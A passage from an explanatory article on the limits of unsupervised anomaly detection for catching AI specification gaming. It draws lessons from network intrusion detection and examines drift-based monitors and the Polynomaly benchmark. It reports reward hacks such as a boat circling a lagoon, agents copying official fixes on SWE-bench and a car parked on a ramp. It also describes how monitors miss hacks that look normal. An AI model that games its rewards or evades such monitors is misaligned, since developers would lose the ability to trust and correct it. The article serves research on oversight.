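# Limits of unsupervised anomaly detection for catching specification gaming

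## What are specification gaming and unsupervised anomaly detection?

Specification gaming is behaviour that satisfies the literal statement of a goal while defeating its purpose. For example, a student who copies a classmate's homework gets better marks without learning the material. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) uses this example and finds that the same behaviour is common in artificial agents.

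Anomaly detection uses statistical methods that learn what normal data look like and flag whatever departs from the pattern. Banks use it to spot stolen cards, and computer-security researchers have been trying to catch intruders with it since the 1980s. Developers could try to catch specification gaming the same way, by recording how an AI system behaves when it does its task as intended and raising an alarm when its behaviour moves away from that record. They would not need to know beforehand what the gaming would look like.

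### The boat race

Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described the standard example of specification gaming in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). They were using reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. One of their training games was a boat race called CoastRunners. Most players understand that the goal is to finish the course quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for finishing. Clark and Amodei used the score as the reward, assuming it would be a good enough measure of racing.

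The trained agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each pass to hit them as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, it scored on average 20 per cent more than human players.

In CoastRunners, the game score is the proxy reward, the quantity that the designers measure and the training optimises. Finishing the race is the true objective, which is what the designers want. The goal measure is whatever produces the proxy reward. In CoastRunners it is the scoring code, and elsewhere it may be a set of software tests, a sensor, or a grader. When the gamed specification is a reward signal or an automatic score, specification gaming is usually called reward hacking, and a single instance is called a hack. Some papers treat "specification gaming" and "reward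 hacking" as synonyms, including *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 case histories of surprising AI behaviour.

Dharna and colleagues doubt that a more careful reading of the reward would have prevented the trouble. The agent would probably not have learned to circle if the targets had been laid out a little differently or if there had been no lagoon, so the flaw lay in the combination of scoring rule and racecourse. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines a proxy as unhackable if raising the expected proxy reward can never lower the expected true reward. It shows that, across all possible policies (the rules by which an agent picks its actions), including those that act partly at random, a proxy can be unhackable only if either it or the true reward is constant. Nearly any useful proxy therefore leaves room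 for a hack, though a training run won't necessarily find one.

The score itself does not reveal the hack either. In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, Osei (2026) built a toy world in which a robot can either carry dirt to a bin or throw a rug over it. The proxy reward comes from a sensor that counts the squares that do not look dirty, while the true reward counts deliveries to the bin. Over 20 random layouts, a hand-written policy that only hid dirt ended with a proxy reward of 24.0 and a true reward of 0, and one that delivered it to the bin ended with 23.9 and 3.6. Osei designed this gap between the rewards, but whenever honest work and a hack earn the same score, a detector has to look at what the agent did to earn it.

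### Anomaly detection and misuse detection

*A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann et al., 2020) defines an anomaly as an observation that deviates considerably from some concept of normality. Formally, normal behaviour is a probability distribution, and a point is anomalous if its density under that distribution is at or below a small threshold. The true distribution is rarely known, so the detector estimates it from data. An anomaly under this definition need not be harmful. A patient who survives a cancer for an extraordinarily long time is an anomaly in the same sense as a fraudulent payment.

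Misuse detection, by contrast, starts with descriptions of known bad activity and flags whatever matches them. *Challenging the Anomaly Detection Paradigm* (Gates and Taylor, 2006) gives the example of Snort, which compares incoming network traffic with a library of signatures, each written for a particular attack or worm. Someone has to have seen an attack before anyone can write its signature. In AI monitoring, the counterpart is a supervised monitor, meaning a classifier or language-model judge that its builders have told or trained to recognise a described kind of gaming, such as rewriting the tests that a program is supposed to pass.

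### Three senses of "unsupervised"

An unsupervised detector gets no labelled examples of what it is supposed to find. Researchers use "unsupervised" for at least three setups, which differ in what the detector does get and fail in different circumstances.

In the purest form of unsupervised anomaly detection, the detector receives a single unlabelled dataset and picks out the unusual items. Chandola, Banerjee and Kumar (2009) point out in *Anomaly Detection* that this assumes normal items are far more frequent than anomalies, and that false alarms multiply when they aren't. The assumption can fail badly, as it does in CoastRunners. Once the agent has settled on the lagoon, a dataset of its own races consists mostly of circling, and the anomaly would be a race in which it reached the finish.

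The usual remedy is to train the detector only on data that somebody presumes to be normal. For the boat, that could be recordings of people racing, and endless laps of a lagoon would clearly stand out from them. Chandola and colleagues call this "semisupervised", since in effect all the training data carry the label "normal". Ruff and colleagues find that name confusing. They argue that people can seldom vouch for every item and really assume only that most of the data are normal, which is the unsupervised case with a hopefully small share of contamination. In AI monitoring, the reference data come from a trusted baseline, such as a policy, an earlier checkpoint of a model or a set of outputs that the developers assume to be free of gaming. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) treats the detection of reward hacking this way. The detector is given a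 trusted policy of moderate performance and must decide whether another policy has gone wrong.

A third arrangement compares groups without assuming that any of them behaves properly. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) takes the recorded actions of several AI agents, or of one agent on several tasks, and looks for kinds of action that are overrepresented in one group. For each kind, it subtracts the average density in the other groups from the density in the group under study. The action need not be rare. If one model searches a project's edit history in 8 per cent of its actions and another does so in 1 per cent, the seven-point difference draws attention to the habit. If both do so in 8 per cent, the difference is zero and the comparison misses the habit, however improper.

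### The parts of a monitor

All these monitors have similar parts. The first is the features, which are whatever the monitor records about each item. For a boat, these might be speed, position, distance along the course and targets hit per minute. The choice of features can decide whether an item looks anomalous. On targets per minute alone, the lagoon agent could look like an excellent player, and only its distance along the course would make it look strange. Ruff and colleagues give a similar example with photographs, where a white cat can resemble a dog more closely than it resembles other cats when the images are compared pixel by pixel.

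Items can also vary in size. Chandola and colleagues describe a web attack made up of a buffer overflow, a remote login and a file transfer, where the sequence is anomalous even though each event may be normal on its own. Zhong and colleagues score individual actions, while Pan and colleagues judge a whole policy.

The detector then compares each item with the trusted baseline (or, in a group comparison, with the other groups) and gives it a distance score, which measures how far the item lies from that baseline. The score is often the negative natural logarithm of the item's probability under the baseline. Something that happens half the time in the baseline scores about 0.7, and something that happens once in a thousand times scores about 6.9. A drift-based monitor scores how far a model's behaviour or internal state has moved from the trusted baseline.

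The detector raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. If the normal values of a feature follow a bell curve, about 95 per cent of them lie within 1.96 standard deviations of the mean, so an alarm set at that distance will go off for about 5 per cent of normal items. A team can therefore choose its false alarm rate from the baseline alone, provided that later honest behaviour still resembles the baseline. But to estimate what share of hacks the alarm will catch, the team needs hacks to test on.

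A person or an automatic process then has to handle the alarms. Chandola and colleagues describe an analyst who reads either the top few items on a ranked list or everything above a cutoff. An automatic process could instead block an action or halt a training run. Zhong and colleagues designed their tool to leave the decision to a human reviewer, so they measure it by how many actions the reviewer has to read before reaching the first confirmed problem.

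### Measuring errors and drift

A made-up example is enough to define the terms used for monitors that issue verdicts. Suppose 1,000 coding runs contain 100 hacks (a base rate of 10 per cent), and a monitor flags 80 of the hacks and 45 of the 900 legitimate runs.

| Measure | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | Share of hacks that the monitor flags | 80 of 100, or 80% |
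| False positive rate | Share of legitimate items that the monitor flags | 45 of 900, or 5% |
| Precision | Share of alarms that are real hacks | 80 of 125, or 64% |

Precision depends on the base rate as well as on the monitor, so it falls as hacks become rarer even if the other two figures stay the same.

All three figures also change with the threshold. To compare monitors without fixing one, researchers use the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen hack scores higher than a randomly chosen legitimate item, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For example, if three hacks have anomaly scores of 9, 6 and 4, and four legitimate runs have scores of 7, 3, 2 and 1, the hack scores higher in ten of the twelve possible pairs, and the AUROC is 10/12, or about 0.83. Even with this fairly high AUROC, a threshold that avoids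 every false alarm must be above 7, where it catches only one of the three hacks.

Drift needs a different kind of measure, one that compares two whole distributions. The usual one in language-model training is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For distributions P and Q it is the sum, over all outcomes, of P's probability times the natural logarithm of the ratio of P's probability to Q's:

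KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln [P(x) / Q(x)]

The divergence is measured in nats. Suppose the trusted version of a coding agent edits a test file in 10 per cent of its tasks and a later version does so in 50 per cent. The divergence of the later version from the trusted one is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9), or about 0.51 nats. Swapping the two versions gives about 0.37 nats, so the order matters. Two identical distributions have a divergence of zero. If the later version sometimes does something that has zero probability under the trusted version, its divergence from the trusted version is infinite.

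Developers already compute this quantity when they train a language model on human preferences. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) explains that they commonly maximise the reward minus a penalty proportional to the KL divergence between the model and a fixed reference model. The penalty limits how far the model drifts from the reference model during training. A drift-based monitor can use the same KL divergence as a warning.

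### Why the idea attracts, and what it assumes

Unsupervised anomaly detection is attractive because nobody can list every hack in advance. By April 2020, Krakovna and colleagues had collected around 60 examples of specification gaming, and they traced many failures to assumptions that had never occurred to the designer. Agents can also find a new exploit after designers fix an old one. Dharna and colleagues describe how researchers rewarded agents in the strategy game StarCraft II for damaging enemy units, some of which have shields that regenerate. The agents learned to let the shields recover so that they could damage them again. After the researchers closed that loophole, the agents found a way to break the game simulator.

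Gaming can also appear abruptly. In a traffic simulation by Pan and colleagues, small models learned to merge a car onto a highway as intended, but larger ones stopped the car on the ramp. This raised the average speed, which was the proxy, but worsened the average commute time, which was the true objective. The behaviour changed qualitatively at a certain model size, and the trend across smaller models gave little warning.

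A capable language-model judge does not necessarily catch specification gaming. On SWE-bench, a benchmark that asks AI agents to fix known bugs in real software, some agents looked up the official fix in the project's edit history and copied it. Zhong and colleagues showed one such action to Claude Opus 4.6, which rated it as routine investigation. The same judge recognised the problem when given a report that described the exploit. This is a single case, and Zhong and colleagues do not claim that judges will stay unreliable. They worry about kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has yet prepared the judge to recognise.

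An anomaly detector needs no such preparation, but it works only if gaming looks different from normal behavior. In the words of Zhong and colleagues, a model that exploits a loophole in a benchmark "exhibits actions absent from well-behaved baselines". Dorothy Denning founded anomaly-based intrusion detection in 1987 on a similar expectation, that breaking into a system involves abnormal use of it and can therefore be detected from abnormal patterns of use.

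Gates and Taylor noticed that the field had conflated the claim that attacks are anomalous with the claim that anomalous activity is malicious. For an AI monitor, the first claim is that hacks show features that honest work lacks, and the monitor misses hacks when this is wrong. The second is that behaviour outside the baseline is probably a hack, and the monitor raises false alarms when this is wrong. Both claims hold for the lagoon agent, which may be part of why using anomaly detection to catch hacks looks so plausible. Gates and Taylor allowed that Denning's assumption was perhaps right for the single computers of 1987, but argued that it broke down on the far more variable networks of 2006. Four years later, Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked why so few machine-learning detectors had made it into everyday use.

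## Why did anomaly detection disappoint in network security?

Denning's 1987 model monitored the users of a single computer. It kept a profile of each person's habits, such as how often they logged in, how many password attempts failed, how long sessions lasted and how much of the machine's resources they used. It treated a large departure from the profile as a possible break-in. This premise is plausible at this scale, since a thief with a stolen password would probably use the account differently from its owner.

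Denning left open whether the anomalies that such a system finds are really intrusions, and whether it finds most intrusions. Nineteen years later, Gates and Taylor complained that researchers had tried to answer neither question, and had meanwhile extended the premise from single computers to whole networks.

By 2010, researchers had tried histograms, Bayesian networks, neural networks, clustering and many other methods. But Sommer and Paxson (2010), in *Outside the Closed World*, found that network operators used hardly any machine-learning detectors and relied on Snort and its signatures instead. This was odd, because machine learning was doing well at reading printed text, translating, recommending products and filtering spam. Sommer and Paxson argued that finding intrusions differs from those tasks in several ways, each of which makes a learned detector harder to use.

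### Learning from normal examples alone

A spam filter learns from examples of both spam and legitimate mail, so it only has to decide which group a new message resembles. An anomaly detector is trained only on normal traffic. Its designers have to treat everything unlike those examples as an attack, which Sommer and Paxson call the closed-world assumption. This is safe only if the examples cover nearly everything normal. If they don't, the detector will flag traffic from an unfamiliar but harmless program just as it would an attack, and the training data provides no way to tell the two apart. Sommer and Paxson allowed that the assumption can work well when the model of normality is very precise or when mistakes do little harm.

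Sommer and Paxson used Amazon's recommendations, which rely on finding products that customers tend to buy together, to illustrate the difficulty. An anomaly detector working on the same data would look for products that customers do not buy together, and it would return an enormous list with little meaning because many pairs of products have no buyers in common. Sommer and Paxson concluded that machine learning is probably better at finding variations on known attacks than at discovering new ones, although people wanted anomaly detection in order to discover new attacks.

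*Open-World Network Intrusion Detection* (Rimmer, Nadeem and colleagues, 2022) calls anomaly detection inherently "open-world" and applies the term "closed world" to misuse detectors, because a classifier trained on known attacks is built on the assumption that no new kind will turn up. Anomaly detectors can still be called closed-world in another sense, because they work as if they had seen every kind of normal behaviour.

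### Expensive mistakes

Errors do more harm in intrusion detection than in book recommendation, where a bad suggestion loses the shop almost nothing, or in text scanning, where a spell-checker can repair many of them. Every false alarm takes up an analyst's time, and a single missed attack can endanger an organisation's whole network. Makers of spam filters can choose to let some junk through because losing a real message is worse. In intrusion detection both kinds of error are serious, so moving the alarm threshold only trades one for the other. Sommer and Paxson also cited Stefan Axelsson's calculation that, when attacks are rare, even a very low false positive rate can make a detector unusable.

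Researchers had tolerated high false alarm rates. Gates and Taylor cite one team that reported that a detection rate of 88.1 per cent raised the false alarm rate "to only 4.6%". Another team's detector caught 99.9 per cent of the attacks in a test set, with a false alarm rate of 14 per cent. Gates and Taylor could not tell whether that rate referred to packets, sessions or something else, which greatly affects how many alarms someone has to read. They estimated that even a 1 per cent rate can produce thousands of alerts a day. They also doubted that administrators, already busy with software patches, firewall rules and known threats, would have the time or interest to investigate unexplained anomalies.

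### The semantic gap

An anomaly detector might raise an alarm because a machine's web traffic does not match its usual profile. The operator still has to work out what the mismatch means and whether to act on it. Sommer and Paxson called this difference between a statistical finding and a useful report the semantic gap. If the traffic was unusual but harmless, the operator will count the alarm as false even though the detector correctly identified an anomaly.

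Local rules widen the gap. Sommer and Paxson give the example of an organisation that tolerates peer-to-peer file sharing as long as nobody shares inappropriate content and the volume stays modest. To report a breach, a detector would need a definition of what that organisation considers inappropriate or excessive. Reporting only that somebody is sharing files would be of little use unless the organisation banned file sharing outright. In Sommer and Paxson's experience, such vague policies were common.

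The features also limit what a detector can find. A detector that records only who contacted whom and how many bytes they exchanged can't assess the content of a shared file, however good its statistics are. Sommer and Paxson made a similar point about personal data leaving a network. A programmer can easily write a rule that recognises a social security number, because the format is fixed. A detector trained on ordinary traffic without such a description is unlikely to single out one string of digits as more important than another.

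Gates and Taylor collected cases of anomalies that were not malicious. A 1990 study of a computer science department's network traced its anomalies to a flood of broadcast messages, a malfunctioning device, a new network protocol and a graduate student's project. A 2005 study used changes in the spread of addresses and ports to detect eight classes of anomaly, and only four, including port scans and worms, were potentially malicious. The others included equipment outages and sudden surges of legitimate visitors. An anomaly detector can therefore work as intended and still give a security team many irrelevant alerts.

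### Traffic without a stable normal

Traffic varies far more than people tend to expect, even within one network. Sommer and Paxson noted that bandwidth, connection length and the mix of applications can all change unpredictably over periods from seconds to hours.

Ethernet traffic recorded in August 1989 looks similarly jagged whether it is plotted as packets per hundredth of a second, packets per 100 seconds, or at scales in between. If the counts in successive intervals were independent, averaging over m intervals would divide their variance by m, and the bursts would soon smooth out. In "self-similar" traffic like this, the variance shrinks only in proportion to m<sup>−β</sup>, with β between 0 and 1. If β were 0.4, for example, averaging over 100 intervals would reduce the variance about 6-fold instead of 100-fold. A detector designed on the assumption that ordinary fluctuations average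 out will therefore raise alarms at ordinary bursts.

The content of traffic is just as irregular. For *An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation Data*, Mahoney and Chan (2003) recorded traffic to a university department's server over ten weeks. Of the 24,924 outside addresses that opened connections, 53 per cent appeared only in the second half of the data. Some web requests contained misspelled keywords, such as "Connnection". A detector that flags values it has never seen would raise alarms at such traffic indefinitely, because new values keep appearing.

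Regular retraining can help a profile keep up with changing behaviour. Denning had already proposed giving recent behaviour more weight, but Gates and Taylor found that later researchers typically said nothing about updating their detectors. But retraining also adds any attacks in the new data to the profile of normal behaviour.

### Attacks inside the baseline

Many detectors needed training data without attacks, and others assumed that attacks were rare enough to stand out. Gates and Taylor doubted both assumptions. On one arbitrarily chosen day, 138 outside machines each scanned at least 25,000 addresses at the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. The machines made about 8 million connection attempts, more than twice the number of successful incoming connections that day. A clustering method that labels its smallest groups as attacks would fail badly on this traffic, because the scans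 would form one of the largest groups. Gates and Taylor suggested, perhaps only half seriously, that it might be time to use anomaly detection to find the legitimate traffic.

These figures count scans as attacks, as Gates and Taylor acknowledge. A scan only looks for a way in, so serious attacks, such as successful break-ins, may still have been rare. But the figures do show that a recording of real traffic will hardly ever be clean. Taylor had learned this in earlier work on a detector called NATE, whose developers had to screen traffic from a live network extensively before they could train the detector on it.

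Gates and Taylor also questioned whether attacks are necessarily anomalous. They cited experiments in which Tan and colleagues identified the blind spots of a detector on a single computer, then altered an attack to fit inside them. Gates and Taylor thought the variety of network traffic would give attackers even more places to hide.

### Tests that flattered the detectors

Real traffic contains private messages and passwords, so few organisations will release it. In 1998 and 1999, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory therefore built a simulated Air Force network for DARPA, the US military's research agency, and recorded artificial users working while staged attacks took place. The laboratory's page for the *1999 DARPA Intrusion Detection Evaluation Dataset* lists three weeks of training data, two of them free of attacks so that researchers could train anomaly detectors. The 1998 recordings also supplied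 the data for the 1999 KDD Cup, a machine-learning competition. Researchers tested new detectors on the DARPA or KDD Cup data for years afterwards.

*Testing Intrusion Detection Systems* (McHugh, 2000) called the project the only large-scale attempt at an objective evaluation, but found many faults in it. Lincoln Laboratory had said that its background traffic resembled that of real Air Force bases without publishing statistics to show it. McHugh warned that developers might form unrealistic expectations about both detections and false alarms unless somebody could relate performance on this data to performance in the field.

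Mahoney and Chan showed how serious this could be with a detector so simple that, in their words, it "could not possibly work". It checked a single byte in each packet that opened a connection and raised an alarm if that byte's value had not appeared in training. Their best version used the third byte of the sender's address. On the 1999 data, it caught 79 of 177 attacks (45 per cent) with 43 false alarms. The four best systems in the official evaluation had caught between 40 and 55 per cent, with up to 100 false alarms allowed.

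The trick worked because the simulation was too tidy. Only 29 different outside addresses opened connections in the attack-free weeks, so an attacker's address was nearly always new. In another giveaway, many hostile packets carried a "time to live" counter one lower than that of the background traffic, probably because the simulators had generated attacks and normal activity on different machines. When Mahoney and Chan mixed traffic from the university server into the data, the detector that had caught 79 attacks caught none. More serious anomaly detectors also caught fewer attacks on the mixed data. (Gates and Taylor cite this study but report the result the wrong way round, as a rise in detection.)

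By 2010, Sommer and Paxson considered both the DARPA and KDD data unfit for any current study. The attacks were a decade old, and the KDD version added artefacts to those already in the DARPA data. These flaws weaken the evidence for anomaly detection more than they add to the evidence against it, because many of the good results came from tests that could not distinguish detecting attacks from detecting quirks of the simulation.

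### Evasion as a lesser problem

An attacker who knows how a detector works can try to keep their activity within what it classifies as normal. Sommer and Paxson took this possibility seriously but ranked it below the other difficulties. Exploiting the details of a learned model takes time and expertise, and most attackers at the time tried whatever machines they could find and moved on. In many environments, a detector was more likely to fail because of false alarms than because of deliberate evasion.

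In *What Happened to Anomaly Detection?*, Inoue and Somayaji (2007) had reached a similar view about detectors that monitor individual programs. They argued that resisting "mimicry" attacks, which imitate a program's normal behaviour, was no more important than limiting false positives or catching a wide range of attacks, and that concentrating on mimicry would almost inevitably make a detector worse at both.

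This judgement doesn't cover all attackers, only typical ones. Rimmer and colleagues describe "advanced persistent threats", in which skilled people target one organisation, infect only a few machines and keep their communications rare and encrypted to go unnoticed for a long time. Evasion could be the main problem against such attackers.

### Where anomaly detection worked

Sommer and Paxson did find some anomaly detectors in everyday use, mostly ones that worked with heavily aggregated data such as traffic volume per hour or connections per source. Traffic varies from minute to minute but follows fairly dependable daily and weekly patterns. If twice as much traffic crosses a network during today's lunch break as during last week's, something unusual has probably happened. But events this large are easy to spot, and Sommer and Paxson noted that a simple threshold would often find them without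 machine learning.

Anomaly detection has also succeeded with malformed web requests. In an SQL injection, an attacker puts database commands into a website field meant for something like a name or a product number. Rimmer and colleagues report that Zeek, a monitoring tool that Paxson created under the name Bro, can detect such attacks effectively by examining the text of web requests, because the commands contain characters that ordinary requests lack. Zeek builds its profiles according to scripts that people write, so a person has already chosen which part of the traffic to examine.

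In this case, the attack itself produces the anomaly, because it wouldn't work without the odd characters. Mahoney and Chan's single-byte detector provides a similar example. After they added real traffic, the version that read the first byte of the sender's address still caught one type of attack, which used forged addresses from an unassigned range. Most of the header anomalies that were still detectable came from attacks that require writing arbitrary values into the header. Anomaly detection seems to have a good chance of working when people can explain beforehand why an attack must look strange in the feature being measured.

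Both pairs of critics gave advice that fits this pattern. Sommer and Paxson told researchers to state what threat they had in mind, aim at a narrow class of attacks and explain why machine learning suited it. They also told them to examine correct detections as well as false alarms, to learn what the detector was responding to. They recommended testing on real traffic from large networks. If privacy prevented the release of that traffic, researchers could send their analysis software to the data's owners, who would run it and return the results.

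Gates and Taylor suggested deciding which malicious activities mattered, working out which of their characteristics might look anomalous, and then detecting those. They also wanted detectors to sort anomalies into types, because the most unusual event is not necessarily the most important one. Finally, they proposed a shared set of real traffic that researchers would label together and renew every year. Each proposal gives up some of anomaly detection's original promise. For example, a team that has to specify in advance what kind of attack it is looking for is already partway to misuse detection.

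### The record since 2010

Newer methods have not closed the gap between research and practice. In a 2018 Security Boulevard column, *Network Anomaly Detection Track Record in Real Life?*, a practitioner described a long-held impression that no true anomaly-based network detector had ever succeeded commercially or operationally, apart from small achievements such as spotting port scans. That is one person's opinion, but Rimmer and colleagues reached a milder version of it in their 2022 review, writing that commercial products very rarely use anomaly detection by itself and usually combine it with misuse detection. *ML Defender (aRGus NDR)* (2026), which presents a detector for organisations with few resources, describes a persistent gap between academic prototypes and production systems and cites Sommer and Paxson to explain it.

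Deep neural networks can learn their own features, which saves experts a lot of work, but Rimmer and colleagues point out that these features have no clear meaning to a person. An analyst may find an alarm even harder to interpret as a result. The spread of encryption also threatens one of the few things anomaly detectors did well, because it hides the text of web requests from anyone monitoring the network. Network monitoring increasingly relies on summaries of who communicated with whom, when and how much.

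Data are no longer so scarce. *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025) reviews 89 public collections. But good test results are still unreliable. Campos (2026) showed this in *An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection* by repeating common experiments under stricter conditions. Researchers often shuffle a dataset and train on 70 per cent of it. Because one attack campaign can generate thousands of nearly identical records, shuffling puts some in the training set and some in the test set, and a classifier can score well just by recognising the campaign. Campos instead tested on whole campaigns held out of training, or on whole days where the data did not identify campaigns.

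The table shows the best result in each setting for classifiers that separate attacks from benign traffic. The F1 score combines precision and the true positive rate, and a perfect score is 1.

| How Campos tested the classifiers | Precision | True positive rate | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 benchmark, shuffled | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.997 |
| 2017 benchmark, whole campaigns held out | 0.801 | 0.474 | 0.596 |
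| Corrected 2017 benchmark, whole campaigns held out | 0.989 | 0.912 | 0.949 |
| Trained on 2017 benchmark, tested on 2018 | 0.897 | 0.683 | 0.776 |
| Trained on 2018 benchmark, tested on 2017 | 0.538 | 0.401 | 0.459 |

When campaigns were held out of training, the best classifier caught under half of the attack records, down from nearly all. Much of that drop disappeared after other researchers corrected the benchmark's labels and the way it divided traffic into records, so bad data caused a good part of it. Results were also discouraging when classifiers were trained on one benchmark and tested on the other, even though the two contain similar attacks.

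Campos also found a probable artefact in the 2018 data, similar to those in the DARPA data. A classifier detected cross-site scripting surprisingly well, even though this attack hides in the text of a web request and the records contained none of that text. Campos suspects that the classifier had learned some side effect of how the benchmark's makers staged the attacks.

A detector that does well on a benchmark can also do far worse on a live network. *Passive Hybrid Network-Based Intrusion Detection System (Hybrid-NIDS) Combining Suricata and Random Forest* (2026) describes a system that pairs a learned classifier with Suricata, a signature-based program similar to Snort. The classifier did well on its benchmark, even with exact duplicates removed. In live laboratory sessions it raised almost no alerts, and Suricata made most of the useful detections.

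Campos's experiments and those on the hybrid system mostly used supervised classifiers. Their results are relevant to evaluation and changing conditions, but they don't settle whether learning from normal data alone is a mistake. Campos cites a direct test of unsupervised methods by Verkerken and colleagues, who found that four methods performed well within each of two benchmarks but worse when moved from one to the other. Supervised learning evidently shares several of the problems that Sommer and Paxson described, so training without labels does not cause all of them.

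### Eight reasons to test on AI monitors

Each reason for the disappointment in network security has a possible counterpart in the monitoring of AI systems.

1. A detector that learns only from normal examples cannot tell harmless novelty from an attack. A model that has learned a better way to do its task might look as strange to a monitor as one that has learned to cheat.
2. Mistakes are expensive in both directions, and false alarms swamp the real ones when attacks are rare. For AI monitors, much depends on how often models actually hack.
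3. Some attacks look normal. Their counterpart is the in-distribution hack, whose observable features are common in the trusted baseline.
4. Unusual activity need not break any rule, and the recorded features may not contain what a monitor would need to judge it. This is the semantic gap.
5. Normal behaviour is varied and keeps changing. Developers train a model precisely in order to change what it does.
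6. The baseline may already contain attacks, just as a supposedly trusted checkpoint may already have picked up hacks that nobody noticed.
7. Benchmarks can reward a detector for recognising how somebody staged the attacks. Researchers who plant hacks in order to test a monitor could make the same mistake.
8. Attackers can adapt to the detector. Sommer and Paxson ranked this below the other problems because most attackers weren't trying to, but training a model against a monitor could create that pressure.

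## How do monitors measure drift, and can they tell gaming from learning?

Developers train a model in order to change it, so a monitor that measures how far the model has moved has to separate the changes they wanted from the ones they didn't. Pan and colleagues built the first direct test of whether detectors can do this, a benchmark called Polynomaly in which a detector compares unknown policies with a trusted one.

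### The hacks behind the benchmark

The benchmark came from a study of reward hacking in four simulations: road traffic, a government's response to COVID-19, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. Pan and colleagues wrote nine flawed proxy rewards and trained agents of many sizes on them. For five of the nine, the true reward fell as the agents became more capable. In four of those five, the fall came at a phase transition, a capability threshold where an agent's behaviour changes qualitatively and the true reward drops sharply.

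One example is the car that stood still on the ramp when larger networks controlled it. The agent receives the position and speed of its own car and of the cars just ahead and behind, and it controls only its own acceleration. Each merge slows the highway cars a little. Because there are far more cars on the highway than on the ramp, the average speed is higher if the agent never merges.

In the pandemic simulation, larger networks tightened restrictions earlier than smaller ones. The proxy rewarded this because it kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low, but the proxy left out the political cost of restricting people before they could see signs of an outbreak. Many people would call the early restrictions good policy. They count as a failure only because the true reward includes the political cost, and no one could work that out from the agent's behaviour alone.

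Language models can change just as abruptly during training. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), only two of eight off-the-shelf models learned to exploit a flawed reward during reinforcement learning. When models first went through supervised fine-tuning, which trains them to imitate example answers, all of them began reinforcement learning with a hacking rate near zero but learned to exploit the flawed reward within 100 steps. In two of them, the rate peaked at 80 to 90 per cent.

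### Comparing actions in the same states

Polynomaly's baseline detectors score a policy in four steps.

1. Run the unknown policy, either five times in a traffic task (270 steps each) or 32 times in the pandemic task (200 steps each).
2. At every tenth step in traffic, or every step in the pandemic, record the probabilities that the unknown policy gives to its possible actions. Compute the probabilities that the trusted policy would give in the same state.
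3. Calculate the distance between the two distributions.
4. Combine all the distances into one anomaly score by taking either their mean or their range (the largest minus the smallest).

A large distance means that the trusted policy would probably have acted differently. Pan and colleagues used two measures of distance. If P and Q are the two distributions and M is their average, then the Jensen–Shannon divergence and the Hellinger distance are:

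JSD(P‖Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

H(P, Q) = ½ Σ (√P(x) − √Q(x))²

Unlike the KL divergence, the Jensen-Shannon divergence and the squared Hellinger distance have the same value when the two distributions swap places, and neither can become infinite. The Jensen-Shannon divergence cannot exceed ln 2, or about 0.69, and the squared Hellinger distance cannot exceed 1. If a coding agent goes from editing a test file in 10 per cent of its tasks to 50 per cent, the two measures are about 0.10 and 0.11 respectively.

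When both policies are compared in the same state, a busy road can't raise the score by itself, because the trusted policy faces the same road. Network detectors could not avoid this problem. But the comparison ignores how the agent reached that state. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, give an example from a glucose simulator, where the proxy reward included the cost of insulin. One policy tended to give only slightly less insulin than the trusted policy, so its action distribution stayed close, but over time the patient's glucose moved far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues recommend comparing occupancy measures, which describe how often a policy reaches each state and takes each action there.

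### What the detectors scored

One member of Pan's team labelled each policy as acceptable, problematic or ambiguous by comparing its true reward with that of the others. The team dropped the ambiguous policies, leaving 74 across five tasks, 38 of them problematic. The table gives each detector's AUROC, the best F1 score among the three detectors, and the F1 score from flagging every policy.

| Task and flaw in the proxy | Problematic policies | AUROC, mean Jensen–Shannon | AUROC, mean Hellinger | AUROC, range Hellinger | Best F1 | F1 from flagging everything |
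|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging traffic, wrong weights | 7 of 10 | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.762 | 0.824 | 0.824 |
| Merging traffic, speed measured only near the merge | 9 of 16 | 0.746 | 0.746 | 0.571 | 0.818 | 0.720 |
| Merging traffic, speed in place of commute time | 7 of 23 | 0.527 | 0.554 | 0.714 | 0.842 | 0.467 |
| Traffic bottleneck, wrong weights | 9 of 12 | 0.889 | 0.889 | 0.741 | 0.900 | 0.857 |
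| Pandemic, political cost left out | 6 of 13 | 0.452 | 0.595 | 0.881 | 0.923 | 0.632 |

The AUROCs run from 0.45 to 0.89, and every detector fell below 0.6 on at least one task. The third row is the parked car, the hack that best shows why such a detector would be useful. Both detectors that averaged the distances did little better than chance on it. The detector that used their range did better on the parked car and pandemic tasks, perhaps because averaging hides a few moments of strong disagreement, but it did worse than the mean on the other three.

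Pan and colleagues took the variation as a sign that future detectors could beat all of these baselines. They may be right, but a team with only a trusted policy would not know which of the three to use. It would need labelled examples of hacking to find out, and the method was meant to work without them.

The samples are also small. In the first row, seven problematic and three acceptable policies make 21 pairs, so an AUROC of 0.810 means the detector ordered 17 of them correctly. One more mistake would have lowered the score by about 0.05.

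### The score for flagging everything

The F1 scores look better than the AUROCs, but some of them carry no information. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and the true positive rate. Suppose that a share p of the policies is problematic and a detector flags all of them. It catches every problematic policy, so its true positive rate is 1, and a share p of its alarms is correct, so its precision is p. Its score is therefore:

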